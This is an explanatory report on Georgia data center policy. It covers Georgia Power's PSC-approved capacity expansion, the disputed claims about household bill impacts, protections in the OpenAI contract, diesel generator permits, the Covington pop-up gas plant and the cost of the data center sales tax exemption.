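In their January 2026 request for reconsideration, the Sierra Club and its allies argued that the evidence didn't show a need for so much capacity by 2031, and they singled out a 757 MW gas unit at Plant McIntosh, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Environmental Groups Demand Georgia PSC Reconsider Data Center Energy Plan Overreach* (2026). Before the settlement, the PSC's staff had also recommended rejecting that unit. In February, commissioners voted 3-2 against reconsidering, with the two new Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, dissenting, according to the Sierra Club's *Georgia PSC Refuses to Reconsider Data Center Energy Plan*.

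### Will bills rise by $20 or fall by $15?

After the February vote, a Sierra Club organizer said Georgia Power "will make our bills go up by about $20 a month" to serve data centers. The number comes from the PSC staff's November testimony, in which Newsome and colleagues divided the $3.4 billion yearly cost of the new supply by the 165.7 million megawatt-hours that Georgia Power expected to need in 2031. That comes to about $20 per megawatt-hour, or about $20 a month for a typical household, which uses one megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours) a month.

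The calculation doesn't subtract what data centers will pay toward the new supply beyond an average share. The staff presented it as what customers could face if the new demand and revenue failed to appear, but the Sierra Club presented it as a prediction. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out the cost of new transmission lines for large customers. And if the data centers didn't come, Georgia Power would sell less electricity, so each household would owe more. With sales a fifth below the forecast, the same $3.4 billion would work out to about $26 a month.

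Georgia Power argues that data centers will lower household bills by paying a share of costs that other customers would otherwise cover. Its chief executive, Greene (2026), wrote in *Data centers raise electric prices and lower reliability, but not in Georgia* that customers should soon expect lower bills. In the December settlement, the company promised at least $8.50 a month in "downward pressure" on a typical household's bill in 2029, 2030 and 2031. It raised the figure to $15 a month in August 2026. The company estimates the total benefit at about $950 million a year, according to tED Magazine, an electrical trade publication.

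Georgia Power could keep its promise of "downward pressure" while household bills still rise. Newsday put the typical bill at more than $175 a month in December 2025. If storm repairs, fuel and new equipment would otherwise raise it to $200, a $15 reduction would bring it to $185, about $10 more than before.

Georgia Power owes the $15 only if the PSC approves enough large load contracts to use the capacity it certified in December 2025. The $8.50 has no such condition, so it is more certain.

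It isn't clear whether the promised $950 million benefit is what remains after data centers pay for their own supply. If they are responsible for 80% of the $3.4 billion, they would need to bring in about $2.7 billion a year before anyone else gained. If the $950 million is on top of that, households would benefit considerably. If it is part of what data centers pay toward their own plants, the savings could disappear once those plants enter the rate base. The settlement lists minimum revenue for each year, which would help answer this, but the Georgia Public Service Commission's public copy leaves the amounts blank.

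It is also too early to judge the two claims from current bills. In July 2025, the PSC froze base rates, which cover most costs other than fuel, through the end of 2028. A separate deal in 2026 will save the average household about $4 a month, but most of the new plants won't open until 2028 or later. The 2028 rate case will be the first good test of both claims.

### The OpenAI contract

The contract to supply Project Camellia tested the large load rules sooner. According to The Current (2026), Georgia Power submitted an unsigned 100-page draft on July 15, 2026, for a campus that will use as much power as about three of Plant Vogtle's nuclear reactors produce. The staff had until August 14 to object, and they had not objected to any of the six large load contracts they had already reviewed.

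NRDC, the Sierra Club chapter and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy urged the staff to object this time. They worried that OpenAI might leave before paying for the plants and lines built to serve it, and that households could end up paying roughly half the cost of new generation under the allocation formula. They couldn't identify a specific problem clause because they had seen only the redacted contract.

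The staff had read the full contract and weren't satisfied. On August 13, the PSC's director of utilities, Tom Bond, told commissioners that "unless the company agrees to certain changes, staff would file an objection", according to AJC (2026). Hubbard said the contract's terms didn't protect ratepayers well enough. Georgia Power extended the deadline the same day to allow time for negotiations. On August 26, about an hour before the new deadline, the company and the staff filed a joint letter, and the staff dropped their objection. The contract took effect without a vote by the commissioners.

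The letter, published by the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026), contains the increase to $15 and a new promise that Georgia Power will not ask customers below 100 MW to make up the lost revenue if a data center ends its contract early. The promise applies to every data center contract approved under the 2025 rules, so OpenAI's contract led to stronger protection against the other six customers leaving early.

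Under the letter, a shortfall is calculated across all of these data centers together. Suppose Georgia Power had forecast that serving them over their first contracts would cost $40 billion, but one leaves and total revenue comes to $37 billion, a shortfall of $3 billion. If the departing company pays $1.5 billion in exit fees and Georgia Power resells that company's power for $1 billion, $500 million remains uncovered. Georgia Power can't seek that amount from households. The PSC would decide whether the utility may recover it at all, possibly from other large customers.

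This closes an important gap, but several kinds of cost remain outside the promise:

- It uses forecast costs, so if the plants ended up costing $42 billion, the extra $2 billion would not count as part of the shortfall.
- It covers only the years left in a customer's first contract. If a data center stays for the full term and then leaves, as in the $2.5 billion example, Georgia Power could still ask households to cover the rest of the plant.
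- The company or the staff can seek changes if a new law or regulation seriously affects the agreement.

Reactions were mostly favorable but cautious. Shaw, a Republican, said the contract had some of the strongest residential protections in the country, and Johnson said she supported it. Georgia Conservation Voters told The Current (2026) that the deal "might represent the cutting edge" of regulation, but only if the PSC enforces it in 2028. In AJC's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026), Liz Coyle of the consumer group Georgia Watch said the letter was "full of 'ifs'". The chapter and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy called the deal a step forward but "not enough" in the alliance's *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract* (2026).

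The episode weakens the chapter's claim that the PSC has produced no meaningful regulation, because the staff found a problem, threatened to use their power under the rules and won useful concessions. But it also shows that the rules were not enough by themselves. For more than a year, Georgia's protection against early exits depended on minimum bills and fees that the public couldn't see, and the staff asked for more only when an enormous customer arrived. Bob Sherrier of the Southern Environmental Law Center told AJC that the dispute exposed "big problems with the data center contracts" in general.

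Households are better protected now than in July, at least through 2031. How well the protection holds up will depend on later commissions, starting with the one that hears the 2028 rate case. Democrats will hold three of the commission's five seats from January, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time* (2026).

Georgia Power must now publish a summary of each new contract and report twice a year on how its data center customers are performing. Those reports could show whether the promised demand is arriving. The letter doesn't say how detailed the reports must be, and the contracts themselves remain secret.

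### What a large load tariff would add

In its consumer guardrail, the chapter asks for a large load tariff and a separate rate class. Georgia could adopt either one without the other.

A large load tariff would replace much of Georgia Power's discretion with published terms that apply to every customer above a certain size. The letter from NRDC and its allies lists what it should contain, with examples from other states:

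| Term | What NRDC and its allies want | What utilities elsewhere have adopted or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Contract length | At least 20 years | At least six tariffs require 15 years or more |
| Minimum bill | Payment for at least 80% of reserved capacity | Usually 75% to 100% |
| Early exit | Minimum charges for the remaining months | Similar fees are common |
| Financial security | Cash or a bank's letter of credit | Dominion in Virginia: $1.5 million per megawatt, less for customers with strong credit |
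| Reducing capacity | The customer pays for any reduction | AEP Ohio forbids it; Appalachian Power allows a 20% cut in year eight with long notice |

Under the 80% rule, a data center that reserved 1,000 MW but used only 600 MW would pay capacity charges on 800 MW. Financial security protects against a customer being unable to pay its exit fee. At Dominion's rate, a project the size of OpenAI's would have to post $4.8 billion, or about $1.4 billion with the largest credit discount.

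Georgia Power's contracts may already contain terms as strict as these. A tariff would let the public check the terms and would prevent the utility from offering a favored customer an easier deal. The public could also see if a later PSC weakened the terms, because it would have to change a public document.

Flexibility also has some advantages. A company might choose an electric cooperative instead if the tariff demanded too much security, and a fixed tariff could be too lenient for an unusually risky customer. To guard against that leniency, the PSC could set minimum terms in the tariff and let Georgia Power negotiate stricter ones. NRDC and its allies also want commissioners to vote on any contract above a certain size, such as 500 MW of demand or $1 billion of new investment.

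### What a separate rate class would add

When a utility puts data centers in the same class as factories and hospitals, the class totals can hide a shortfall in what the data centers pay. If data centers had their own class, a cost study would report their costs and payments separately.

John Wilson, an expert witness for the three groups, warned that Georgia Power can sign contracts years before the next cost study shows their effect on other customers. If a contract's rates turn out to be too low, it may be too late to change them. Regular studies between rate cases would help, and the PSC ordered some cost allocation studies in 2024.

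A new class also wouldn't fix the allocation formula. In the earlier illustration, the data center needs new plants that cost $2 billion a year, but under the formula it pays one-sixth of the $7 billion total, or about $1.17 billion, whether or not it has its own class. Other customers would cover the remaining $833 million unless the PSC charged the cost of the new plants directly to the customers that made them necessary, or set minimum bills high enough to have the same effect.

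Charging data centers directly for the new plants would come closest to the chapter's demand for full cost of service, but it would depart from the usual practice of charging old and new customers the same average rates. A growing factory or a new subdivision also adds to demand, and data center companies could fairly ask why only they must pay for the newest plants. The best answer is probably that a 3,200 MW campus is large enough to force a utility to build a power plant, while a single subdivision is not.

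### The failed Georgia bills

Two bills in the 2026 session would have written ratepayer protections into state law. According to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation, Senate Bill 34 would have stopped utilities from putting certain data center costs into general rates unless data centers paid them "solely" or "substantially". The word "substantially" could have allowed considerable cost shifting, because a court or the PSC would have had to decide what counted as substantial. The bill remained in the Senate.

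House Bill 1063 would have required any new contract with a data center above a certain size to include terms that keep other customers from paying the added cost of serving the data center. This would have put much the same protection as the PSC's rule into statute. The bill passed the House but didn't become law.

The PSC said it agreed "philosophically" with SB 34 but opposed putting a single customer class into state law. Bond told senators that limiting the commission's flexibility would be "risky". Georgia Power argued that a new law would duplicate the rules and make it harder to balance affordability, reliability and growth. The August negotiations give Bond's argument some support, since the staff could strengthen the protections within weeks instead of waiting for the next legislative session. But a law could have set minimum protections and still let the PSC add to them.

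### The federal pledge and other states' laws

In March 2026, seven technology companies made the Ratepayer Protection Pledge with President Trump, committing to build, bring or buy all the energy their data centers use, according to McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation*. The pledge is voluntary, so a household has no obvious remedy if a company breaks it. Companies might still keep it to protect their reputations, and a PSC commissioner could cite it when questioning a contract that required less.

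In July, a House committee unanimously advanced H.R. 9340, a bill that would put ratepayer protections into federal law and require large data center customers to report information. The vote suggests the idea has support in both parties. Like the federal moratorium bills, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

Several states have already acted:

| State | Measure in 2026 | What it does |
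|---|---|---|
| Florida | SB 484, May | Bars utilities from passing data center infrastructure costs to ratepayers |
| Tennessee | HB 1847, May | Bars shifting the cost of data centers' grid connections and capacity upgrades to households |
| Oklahoma | HB 2992, May | Requires separate terms and tariffs for large data centers |
| New Jersey | A796, July | Creates a large load rate class and lets data centers reduce their capacity obligations by funding efficiency and storage for other customers |
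| Pennsylvania | Executive order, August | Makes developers above 25 MW pay all capital costs of the power plants and grid upgrades they need |

These measures are too new to show whether they keep bills down. Florida's and Tennessee's bans also depend on regulators deciding which costs data centers caused, and Georgia's formula can assign those costs incorrectly. Georgia already has an order against shifting "any of the costs", so copying one of these bans would mainly make the existing protection harder to repeal. Oklahoma's separate tariffs and New Jersey's rate class would add more, because Georgia has neither.

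## Power plants, flexible demand and backup generators

Natural gas accounts for about 59% of the capacity that the PSC approved in December 2025. The chapter instead wants clean energy, efficiency and flexible demand to meet data center growth, and batteries to replace diesel backup generators.

### What Georgia Power is building and keeping open

Georgia Power is adding gas, batteries and solar while postponing the retirement of older coal, oil and gas units. Most of the figures below come from the Georgia Public Service Commission's December order. Power Magazine gives the sizes of the older units, and S&P Global (2025) reported Georgia Power's proposed closing dates. The solar and nuclear figures come from WSB-TV's *New Georgia solar projects are scheduled to start operation by 2029* (2026) and World Nuclear News' *Georgia Power plans additional nuclear capacity*.

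| Source | Plants | Capacity | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New gas | Five efficient "combined-cycle" units at Plants Bowen, Wansley and McIntosh | 3,692 MW | Open 2029–2030 |
| New gas and oil | Three turbines at Plant Yates | 1,300 MW | Approved August 2024 |
| Purchased gas power | Contracts with five plants | 2,125 MW | Begin 2028–2030 |
| Batteries | December 2025 projects, some paired with solar | 4,019 MW | Open 2027–2030 |
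| Batteries | Earlier projects | 765 MW | Approved December 2024 |
| Solar | Seven contracts | 1,137 MW | Open by 2029 |
| Coal | Plant Scherer Unit 3 | 648 MW | Closes 2035 or 2038, not 2028 |
| Oil and gas | Plant Gaston | 566 MW | Closes end of 2034, not 2028 |
| Nuclear upgrades | Plants Vogtle and Hatch | 112 MW | 2028–2034 |

Georgia Power also plans to run its coal units at Plant Bowen beyond 2034. Bowen and Scherer together provide about 4,000 MW, according to Georgia Power's *Georgia Public Service Commission approves plan* (2025). The PSC has approved the Vogtle upgrade but only preliminary work at Hatch.

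The table's figure for batteries is nearly as large as its figure for gas, but batteries only store electricity that other plants generate. If the new solar farms average 25% of their capacity over a year, they will generate about 2.5 million megawatt-hours. The new combined-cycle units would generate about 22.6 million if they averaged 70%, so gas would supply most of the new energy.

Georgia Power's next round of projects may also favor gas. *An Obscure Utility Calculation Is Putting a Thumb on the Scale* (Krugman, 2026) reported that a little-known calculation may give fossil fuel projects an edge as the utility chooses suppliers.

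### How much carbon the plants could add

The estimate below uses typical emission rates and assumes how often each plant will run.

| Plants | Average output | CO2 per megawatt-hour | Added CO2 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combined-cycle gas, 3,692 MW | 70% of capacity | 0.35 metric tons | 7.9 million metric tons |
| Yates turbines, 1,300 MW | 10% | 0.55 metric tons | 0.6 million metric tons |
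| Scherer Unit 3, 648 MW | 50% | 1 metric ton | 2.8 million metric tons |

The total is about 11 million metric tons a year, roughly what 2.5 million typical cars emit. It excludes Bowen's coal units, methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines, and the power bought from gas plants, some of which those plants would have generated anyway.

The total would be lower if the new plants replaced dirtier ones. If a quarter of the combined-cycle output replaced coal power, the increase would fall by half. That much replacement seems unlikely while demand is growing quickly and Georgia Power is keeping its coal plants open. Project Camellia alone, running at 80% of full power, would use about 22.4 million megawatt-hours a year, nearly as much as the new combined-cycle units would generate.

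Georgia Power says it has cut its greenhouse gas emissions by more than 60% since 2007, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power doubles down on gas amid soaring emissions* (2025). Its parent, Southern Company, aims for net-zero emissions by 2050, when the new gas plants will be about 20 years old, less than halfway through their expected lives. To meet the target, the company would have to capture or offset the plants' emissions, switch their fuel or close them early. Stephen Smith of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy warns that future environmental rules could force closures while customers still owe money on the plants.

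The plants also emit pollutants that affect people nearby. Georgia Power broke ground on the Bowen expansion in the summer of 2026 while environmental groups were challenging its air permit. The groups argue that the expansion will worsen ozone in the Atlanta region, according to Rocha (2026), in *Georgia Power breaks ground on natural gas expansion at Plant Bowen*. The Current GA's *The Tide* (2026) reported on an August hearing over a draft air permit for new units at Plant McIntosh.

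### Annual and hourly matching

A company can claim to run on clean energy through annual or hourly matching. Annual matching means buying as much clean electricity over a year as the company uses, while hourly matching requires clean plants or batteries to cover its use in every hour.

A data center that draws a constant 1,000 MW uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. About 4,000 MW of Georgia solar could generate that much and so meet an annual standard. On an average day, the panels might produce 2,400 MW for ten hours and nothing for the other fourteen, directly covering only 42% of the data center's use. The rest of their output would go to other customers, and other plants would power the data center at night.

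Covering those fourteen hours would take 14,000 megawatt-hours of storage, before any losses. If every battery in the December 2025 approval held four hours of power, as some do, they would store about 16,000 megawatt-hours. That is just enough to power one such data center for one night, and a week of winter clouds would require much more.

The chapter doesn't specify which of these standards it wants, but it rules out fossil fuels for "all data center load growth". That suggests hourly matching, because a data center can meet an annual standard while gas plants supply its power every night.

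### Does constant demand require gas?

Georgia Power argues that it needs "dispatchable" plants, which operators can turn up or down as demand changes. It forecasts that its winter peak will grow from 16,236 MW in 2024–25 to 25,590 MW in 2031–32. Winter demand often peaks on freezing mornings, when solar panels produce little. Four-hour batteries can help meet that peak but can't supply a data center through several cold, cloudy days. Nuclear plants could, but new reactors take many years to build and the planned upgrades add only 112 MW.

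This is a strong argument against relying on solar and batteries alone, but a weaker one for the amount of gas Georgia Power wants, because the amount needed depends on how many data centers arrive and how flexible they are. In December 2025, the Sierra Club and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy asked the PSC to reject the new units at Bowen, Wansley and McIntosh and to approve only enough batteries, with or without solar, to serve data centers with signed contracts. Their plan would have provided capacity for the busiest hours, but existing gas and coal plants would still have had to generate much of the electricity to charge the batteries and run the data centers.

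Refusing new gas plants could therefore increase emissions if the data centers were still built. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) modeled the US power system with and without new plants. New data centers raised emissions in both cases, but each megawatt-hour of extra supply produced up to 24% less carbon dioxide when utilities could build new plants. Without them, old coal and gas units ran more.

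Efficiency can help more with peaks than with total energy use. About 7.3 million households would have to cut their electricity use by 10% to offset one 1,000 MW data center, and that is more than twice as many customers as Georgia Power has. But if a million homes each used one kilowatt less on a cold morning, perhaps by delaying their water heaters, they would free up 1,000 MW when demand was highest.

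Clean sources probably can't meet all of the growth Georgia Power forecasts by the early 2030s in every hour, but they could if data centers arrived more slowly, as they would under a moratorium. Advocates told the PSC that so much gas generation would also make it harder for technology companies to meet their clean energy goals.

### A charge to fund clean supply

The chapter wants utilities to charge large customers for "incremental" clean energy, meaning supply that would not otherwise exist, but it doesn't suggest a rate. A charge of $5 per megawatt-hour on the 1,000 MW data center would raise about $44 million a year. If reliable clean power cost $20 more per megawatt-hour than gas power, that would cover the difference for a quarter of the data center's electricity, and a $20 charge would cover it for all of the electricity.

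The PSC would also have to decide which projects count as incremental. If data centers paid for solar farms that Georgia Power had already planned, the charge would change who paid without adding clean power. A rule that counted only projects approved after the charge took effect would be easy to apply, but it could still include projects that Georgia Power would have built anyway.

### What a flexible data center saves

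A utility builds enough capacity for its highest peak, plus a reserve in case plants fail. With a 20% reserve, the utility needs 1,200 MW of capacity to serve a 1,000 MW data center that never cuts back. If the data center can reliably cut its use by a quarter during peaks, the utility needs 900 MW and avoids building 300 MW. At $1.5 million per megawatt, that saves $450 million in construction.

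A quarter of Project Camellia's demand is 800 MW, slightly more than the capacity of the 757 MW gas unit planned for McIntosh. If OpenAI could cut its demand by that much whenever the grid was short of power, Georgia Power could have a good case for delaying or canceling a plant of that size.

Flexibility does much less to reduce total energy use. Cutting power use by 250 MW for 100 hours saves 25,000 megawatt-hours, about 0.3% of what a 1,000 MW data center uses in a year. Clean sources would still have to supply the rest to meet the chapter's demand.

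### How much demand could fit on the existing grid

*Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, estimated how much constant new demand 22 US power systems could serve without new plants. It assumed that the new customers would cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the peaks utilities already plan for.

| Share of yearly electricity given up | New demand, US | New demand, Southern Company system |
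|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 6.4 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 7.7 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW | 9.3 GW |

At the 0.25% level, the average cut would last 1.7 hours. In nearly 90% of the hours with cuts, the new customers could keep at least half of their power.

Southern's system also serves Alabama and Mississippi, so Georgia couldn't use all of that room. Georgia Power forecasts that its own peak will grow by about 9.4 GW. The study also leaves out bottlenecks on power lines and limits on how quickly plants can start. Norris and colleagues warn against concluding that the country can do without new capacity.

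In their November 2026 study, Johnson and colleagues found that similar small annual totals can include severe cuts in individual hours. Giving up 0.25% of a year's electricity could mean shutting down completely for 22 hours or running one-eighth below normal for 175 hours. With 50 GW of new demand nationally, the total given up stayed below 0.1%, but in 14 of 16 regions, the new customers had to cut more than 90% of their grid use in at least one hour.

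Location also made a large difference. The Southeast region could take relatively large amounts of new demand because its electricity use is very high for only a few hours. In the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, announced data centers would face cuts in more than 550 hours a year without new plants. Georgia Power would need to model its own system before relying on either result.

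Real trials have involved much smaller cuts. Johnson and colleagues cite one in which an operating AI data center cut its power by 25% for three hours. That result supports the 300 MW saving in the example above, but it doesn't show that data centers can drop almost all their demand.

### Why operators resist

When a data center cuts its power use, expensive chips sit idle and the operator loses output. A 25% cut for 100 hours would cost a site that earns $10 billion a year about $29 million, assuming revenue falls in step with power. That is far less than the cost of the capacity the cut would save. But companies that rent out data center space have promised their tenants uninterrupted power and usually can't switch off the tenants' servers. The type of computing also matters, since an AI company can pause a training run more easily than a hospital can go without its patient records.

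*Shift or curtail?* (2026) finds that cutting electricity use is the cheapest form of flexibility, though a data center can cut only a limited amount. Some companies see an advantage in offering flexibility because it could connect them to the grid sooner. An alliance that Google and Nvidia helped start in September 2026 says flexible operation could fit roughly 100 GW onto the existing US grid. Johnson and colleagues put the practical total at about half that, even with data centers in the best locations.

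In June 2026, federal regulators ordered the six grid operators they oversee to justify or reform their rules for large customers. Georgia Power doesn't belong to any of them, so the PSC will have to take the lead in Georgia. The December settlement required the company to discuss flexibility with large customers and report back within 120 days, according to Perkins Coie's *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power’s Major Generation Expansion*, but it didn't require any data center to be flexible.

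The chapter's demand for flexible power use could also conflict with its demand that diesel generators run only in emergencies. For many operators, starting those generators is the easiest way to use less grid power, so a flexibility rule would need to specify whether running them counts as flexibility.

### Diesel generators and their permits

When grid power fails, a data center's batteries take over instantly but usually last only minutes. Diesel generators start within seconds and then carry the load. Operators like diesel because they can store a day or more of fuel on site and refill the tanks by truck, even if a storm has damaged power lines or gas pipelines.

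Data centers can have many generators. A draft *Air Quality Permit* from Georgia's Environmental Protection Division covers 26 diesel generators at a data center in Fulton County. Core Scientific applied to install 80 generators in Dalton, according to a notice from the same agency.

Companies need an air permit from EPD before they start construction. Many data centers seek a "minor source" permit, which is for sites whose emissions stay below certain thresholds (Rives, 2026, *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision*). Minor permits are faster to get and avoid the extensive reviews that large polluters face. A site can often qualify by accepting a limit on how many hours its generators run.

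### What Tier 4 controls remove

Federal rules let large emergency generators meet the older Tier 2 standard instead of Tier 4. Tier 4 engines typically use a catalyst and a urea solution to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water, and many also have a filter that traps soot. The table compares the most a 3 MW generator could emit under each standard if it ran at full power for 100 hours.

| Pollutant | Tier 2 limit per kWh | Tier 4 limit per kWh | Tier 2 total | Tier 4 total |
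|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons | 6.4 g | 0.86 g | 1,920 kg | 258 kg |
| Soot and other particles | 0.20 g | 0.03 g | 60 kg | 9 kg |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.5 g | 3.5 g | 1,050 kg | 1,050 kg |

Tier 4 cuts the first two groups by about 85%, but it doesn't tighten the carbon monoxide limit or reduce carbon dioxide. The catalyst also works poorly until the exhaust is hot, so it may remove much less during the short monthly tests that make up much of an emergency generator's running time.

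### Cumulative pollution and health

A minor source permit mainly covers one site's emissions over a year, but a regional blackout could start every data center's generators at once. If five neighboring data centers each ran 40 generators of 3 MW, all emitting at the Tier 2 limit, they would together release about 3.8 metric tons of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons an hour, even with each site well within its yearly limit.

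A cumulative study would add up these emissions, use weather data to estimate where they would travel, and compare the hourly pollution near homes and schools with health standards. It would also include the pollution residents already breathe from highways and power plants. The chapter asks for such a study only for existing diesel generators, so unless EPD broadened it, the study could omit new generators and gas engines that run all year.

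Fine particles increase the risk of heart and lung disease and early death. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form ozone, which can trigger asthma attacks. In 2012, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer, largely on evidence from heavily exposed workers.

There is much less direct evidence about people who live near data centers. Most estimates come from computer models, and the results depend heavily on how many hours the generators run. A backup generator that runs 20 hours a year poses a much smaller risk than an engine that runs all year. Air monitors and hourly operating records would help show how large the risk is in Georgia.

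### Batteries as backup

Batteries could replace diesel during short outages, but using them for long outages is expensive. A 100-megawatt data center needs 400 megawatt-hours of storage for four hours and 4,800 for two days. At $200,000 per megawatt-hour, the larger system would cost $960 million. Hurricane Helene left parts of Georgia without power for days in 2024, so operators have good reason to plan for more than four hours.

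The chapter's fallback would allow a data center to use a four-hour battery first and keep Tier 4 diesel generators for longer outages. The battery could also make the site more flexible. Its 400 megawatt-hours could cover a 25% cut in grid use for 16 hours, though the operator would have to keep some of that energy in reserve for outages.

### The Covington gas plant

A data center in Covington, east of Atlanta, is due to run on gas engines around the clock. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in July that the site could have Georgia's first "pop-up" power plant for a data center. VoltaGrid, a Houston company, is installing 33 engines with a total output of 90 MW next to a building owned by the developer Serverfarm. Rives describes the engines as a bridge until Georgia Power can connect the site in about a year.

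The companies began installing generators before they had air permits. A resident noticed the work in June, and Maurice Carter, who runs the nonprofit Sustainable Newton, took photographs. Serverfarm had already installed 36 of its 37 diesel backup generators. EPD ordered VoltaGrid in early July to stop work, and it cited both companies.

Serverfarm said it had consulted the authorities carefully and had not run its backup generators, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). The companies later told regulators they thought they could assemble the generators as long as they didn't connect them to fuel or power systems.

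*State fines companies for ‘pop-up’ power plants for data center* (Swartz, 2026) reports that EPD fined VoltaGrid $11,500 and Serverfarm $31,000. The fines total $42,500, which is $1,000 more than the figure in the headline of WSB-TV's *Data center, “pop-up” power plant fined just $41,500 after starting without permit* (2026). State law allows fines of up to $25,000 a day, according to WSB-TV, so the combined penalty was less than the maximum for two days. Carter said the penalty would not deter companies investing this much.

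The permit conditions will probably matter more than the fines. The companies had applied separately, which let each site count as a small source. Sustainable Newton objected, and EPD's final permit treats the sites as one source with stricter limits. VoltaGrid may run no more than 30 engines at a time. Patrick Anderson of the Southern Environmental Law Center said treating them together cut emissions by about 20% from the original proposal.

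Residents could lose some of that influence because the US Environmental Protection Agency has proposed letting states decide whether to notify the public and hold hearings on minor source permits. Supporters say the change would speed up permits for smaller polluters and let states set their own procedures. Carter said that without public comment, EPD would have issued the Covington permit in March.

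VoltaGrid's engines may also violate state electricity law. One Georgia statute lets a facility generate power for its own use, but here one company would generate the power and another would use it. Opponents also say VoltaGrid can't legally supply a customer in Georgia Power's territory (Kann, 2026, *Regulators to decide if Georgia law allows data center’s pop-up gas power*). VoltaGrid denies breaking the law and says the opponents lack standing. The PSC voted unanimously in August to examine the question and set a hearing for December 9.

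VoltaGrid calls its power plants environmentally friendly. Joe Bozeman, a Georgia Tech engineer, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) that the plants' engines would be cleaner than a coal plant but he would not call them clean energy. The chapter's air guardrail addresses only backup generators, so it might not cover these plants. Its clean energy guardrail would cover them, but the chapter lists it as a "should" item.

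If VoltaGrid wins, more developers could get around PSC limits on new grid supply by installing gas engines.

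## The sales tax exemption

Qualifying data centers in Georgia pay no sales tax on their backup generators or their far more expensive servers. The chapter wants the state to end this exemption. Lawmakers created it in 2018 after lobbying by Switch, which built a data center campus near Atlanta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break*.

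### Who qualifies and for what

Georgia charges sales tax on goods that companies buy in the state and a matching "use tax" on goods they buy elsewhere and bring in. The exemption removes both, including the part that would go to local governments. The Georgia Department of Economic Development's *Georgia Tax Exemptions* lists computers, emergency generators, air handling units, cooling towers and energy storage among the exempt purchases. Some building materials also qualify. Packaged software, printers and repair equipment don't, according to *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), an audit that the University of Georgia prepared for the state.

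A data center needs a certificate from the state revenue commissioner, and so does a customer that installs its own servers in rented space. The data center then has seven years to invest a minimum amount, and it must also create a minimum number of jobs:

| County population | Minimum since May 2022 | Earlier minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30,000 | $25 million and 5 jobs | $100 million and 20 jobs |
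| 30,000–50,000 | $75 million and 10 jobs | $150 million and 20 jobs |
| Over 50,000 | $250 million and 25 jobs | $250 million and 20 jobs |

A job counts only if it provides at least 30 hours a week and pays at least 110% of the county's average wage. The commissioner can require a bond of up to $20 million, which the company forfeits if it invests too little. The minimums don't rise with the size of the project, so OpenAI's $20 billion campus in Effingham County would have to create no more jobs than a $250 million data center there.

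Lower minimums in small counties were meant to draw data centers to rural Georgia. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), a summary of the university's audit, calls the results "mixed", and most of the state's data centers are still around Atlanta.

The exemption ends on December 31, 2031, under the 2022 act published by the Georgia General Assembly. Justice and Shepherd instead give the year as 2033.

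Data centers can also use a second exemption, for technology companies that spend at least $15 million a year on computer equipment. These companies pay a tenth of the state tax on the first $15 million and nothing on the rest, according to *Computer equipment tax break yields little return for Georgia* (Tagami, 2026). A company that bought $1 billion of servers would owe the state about $60,000. This exemption expires at the end of 2028.

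### Why the cost keeps growing

A data center's owner may put up the building once but typically replaces the equipment every three to five years. The state's analysts assume that owners replace 20% of it annually. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 410 (LC 59 0263)* (2026), an official revenue estimate, uses an average local tax rate of 3.49%, on top of the state's 4%. At those rates and constant prices, $1 billion of equipment costs the public this much:

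| | State tax waived | Local tax waived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | $40 million | $34.9 million | $74.9 million |
| Each later year, replacing 20% | $8 million | $7 million | $15 million |
| Ten years in all | $112 million | $97.7 million | $209.7 million |

If companies replaced a third of the equipment each year, the later cost would be about $25 million a year.

If Georgia's data centers added $1 billion of new equipment every year, replacements for older equipment would raise the exemption's annual cost from $74.9 million in the first year to $134.8 million in the fifth.

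A moratorium on construction would leave much of the exemption's cost in place, because existing data centers would still replace equipment tax-free. According to the fiscal note, data centers had put an estimated $33.96 billion of exempt equipment into service by July 2026. Replacing a fifth of that in 2027 would cost state and local governments about $509 million in tax revenue, even with no new construction.

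### From $327 million to $3 billion

Georgia has repeatedly underestimated the exemption's cost. According to the AJC, a 2022 evaluation projected that the state would lose $57 million in 2030, after counting new tax revenue from data centers. Three years later, Justice and Shepherd projected a net loss of $780 million for the same year.

The larger figures in the current debate come from the state's tax expenditure reports, which forecast how much revenue each tax break gives up. They cover more than the audit does:

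| Source | Period | Exemptions counted | Taxes counted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax expenditure report, May 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Both | State and local | $327 million |
| Audit, December 2025 | 2025 | Data center only | State | $474 million |
| Audit, December 2025 | 2026 | Data center only | State | $625 million |
| Tax expenditure report, January 2026 | Fiscal 2026 | Both | State and local | $2.5 billion |
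| Tax expenditure report, January 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Both | State and local | Nearly $3 billion |

Fiscal 2027 began in July 2026. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported the jump from $327 million to $2.5 billion after Good Jobs First, a group critical of business subsidies, publicized it. The chapter's $3 billion figure also comes from Good Jobs First. Local governments would lose about $1.4 billion of that, according to AutoInformed. The remaining $1.6 billion is about 4% of the $38.5 billion state budget described in GBPI's *Georgia Budget Trends Primer for State Fiscal Year 2027*.

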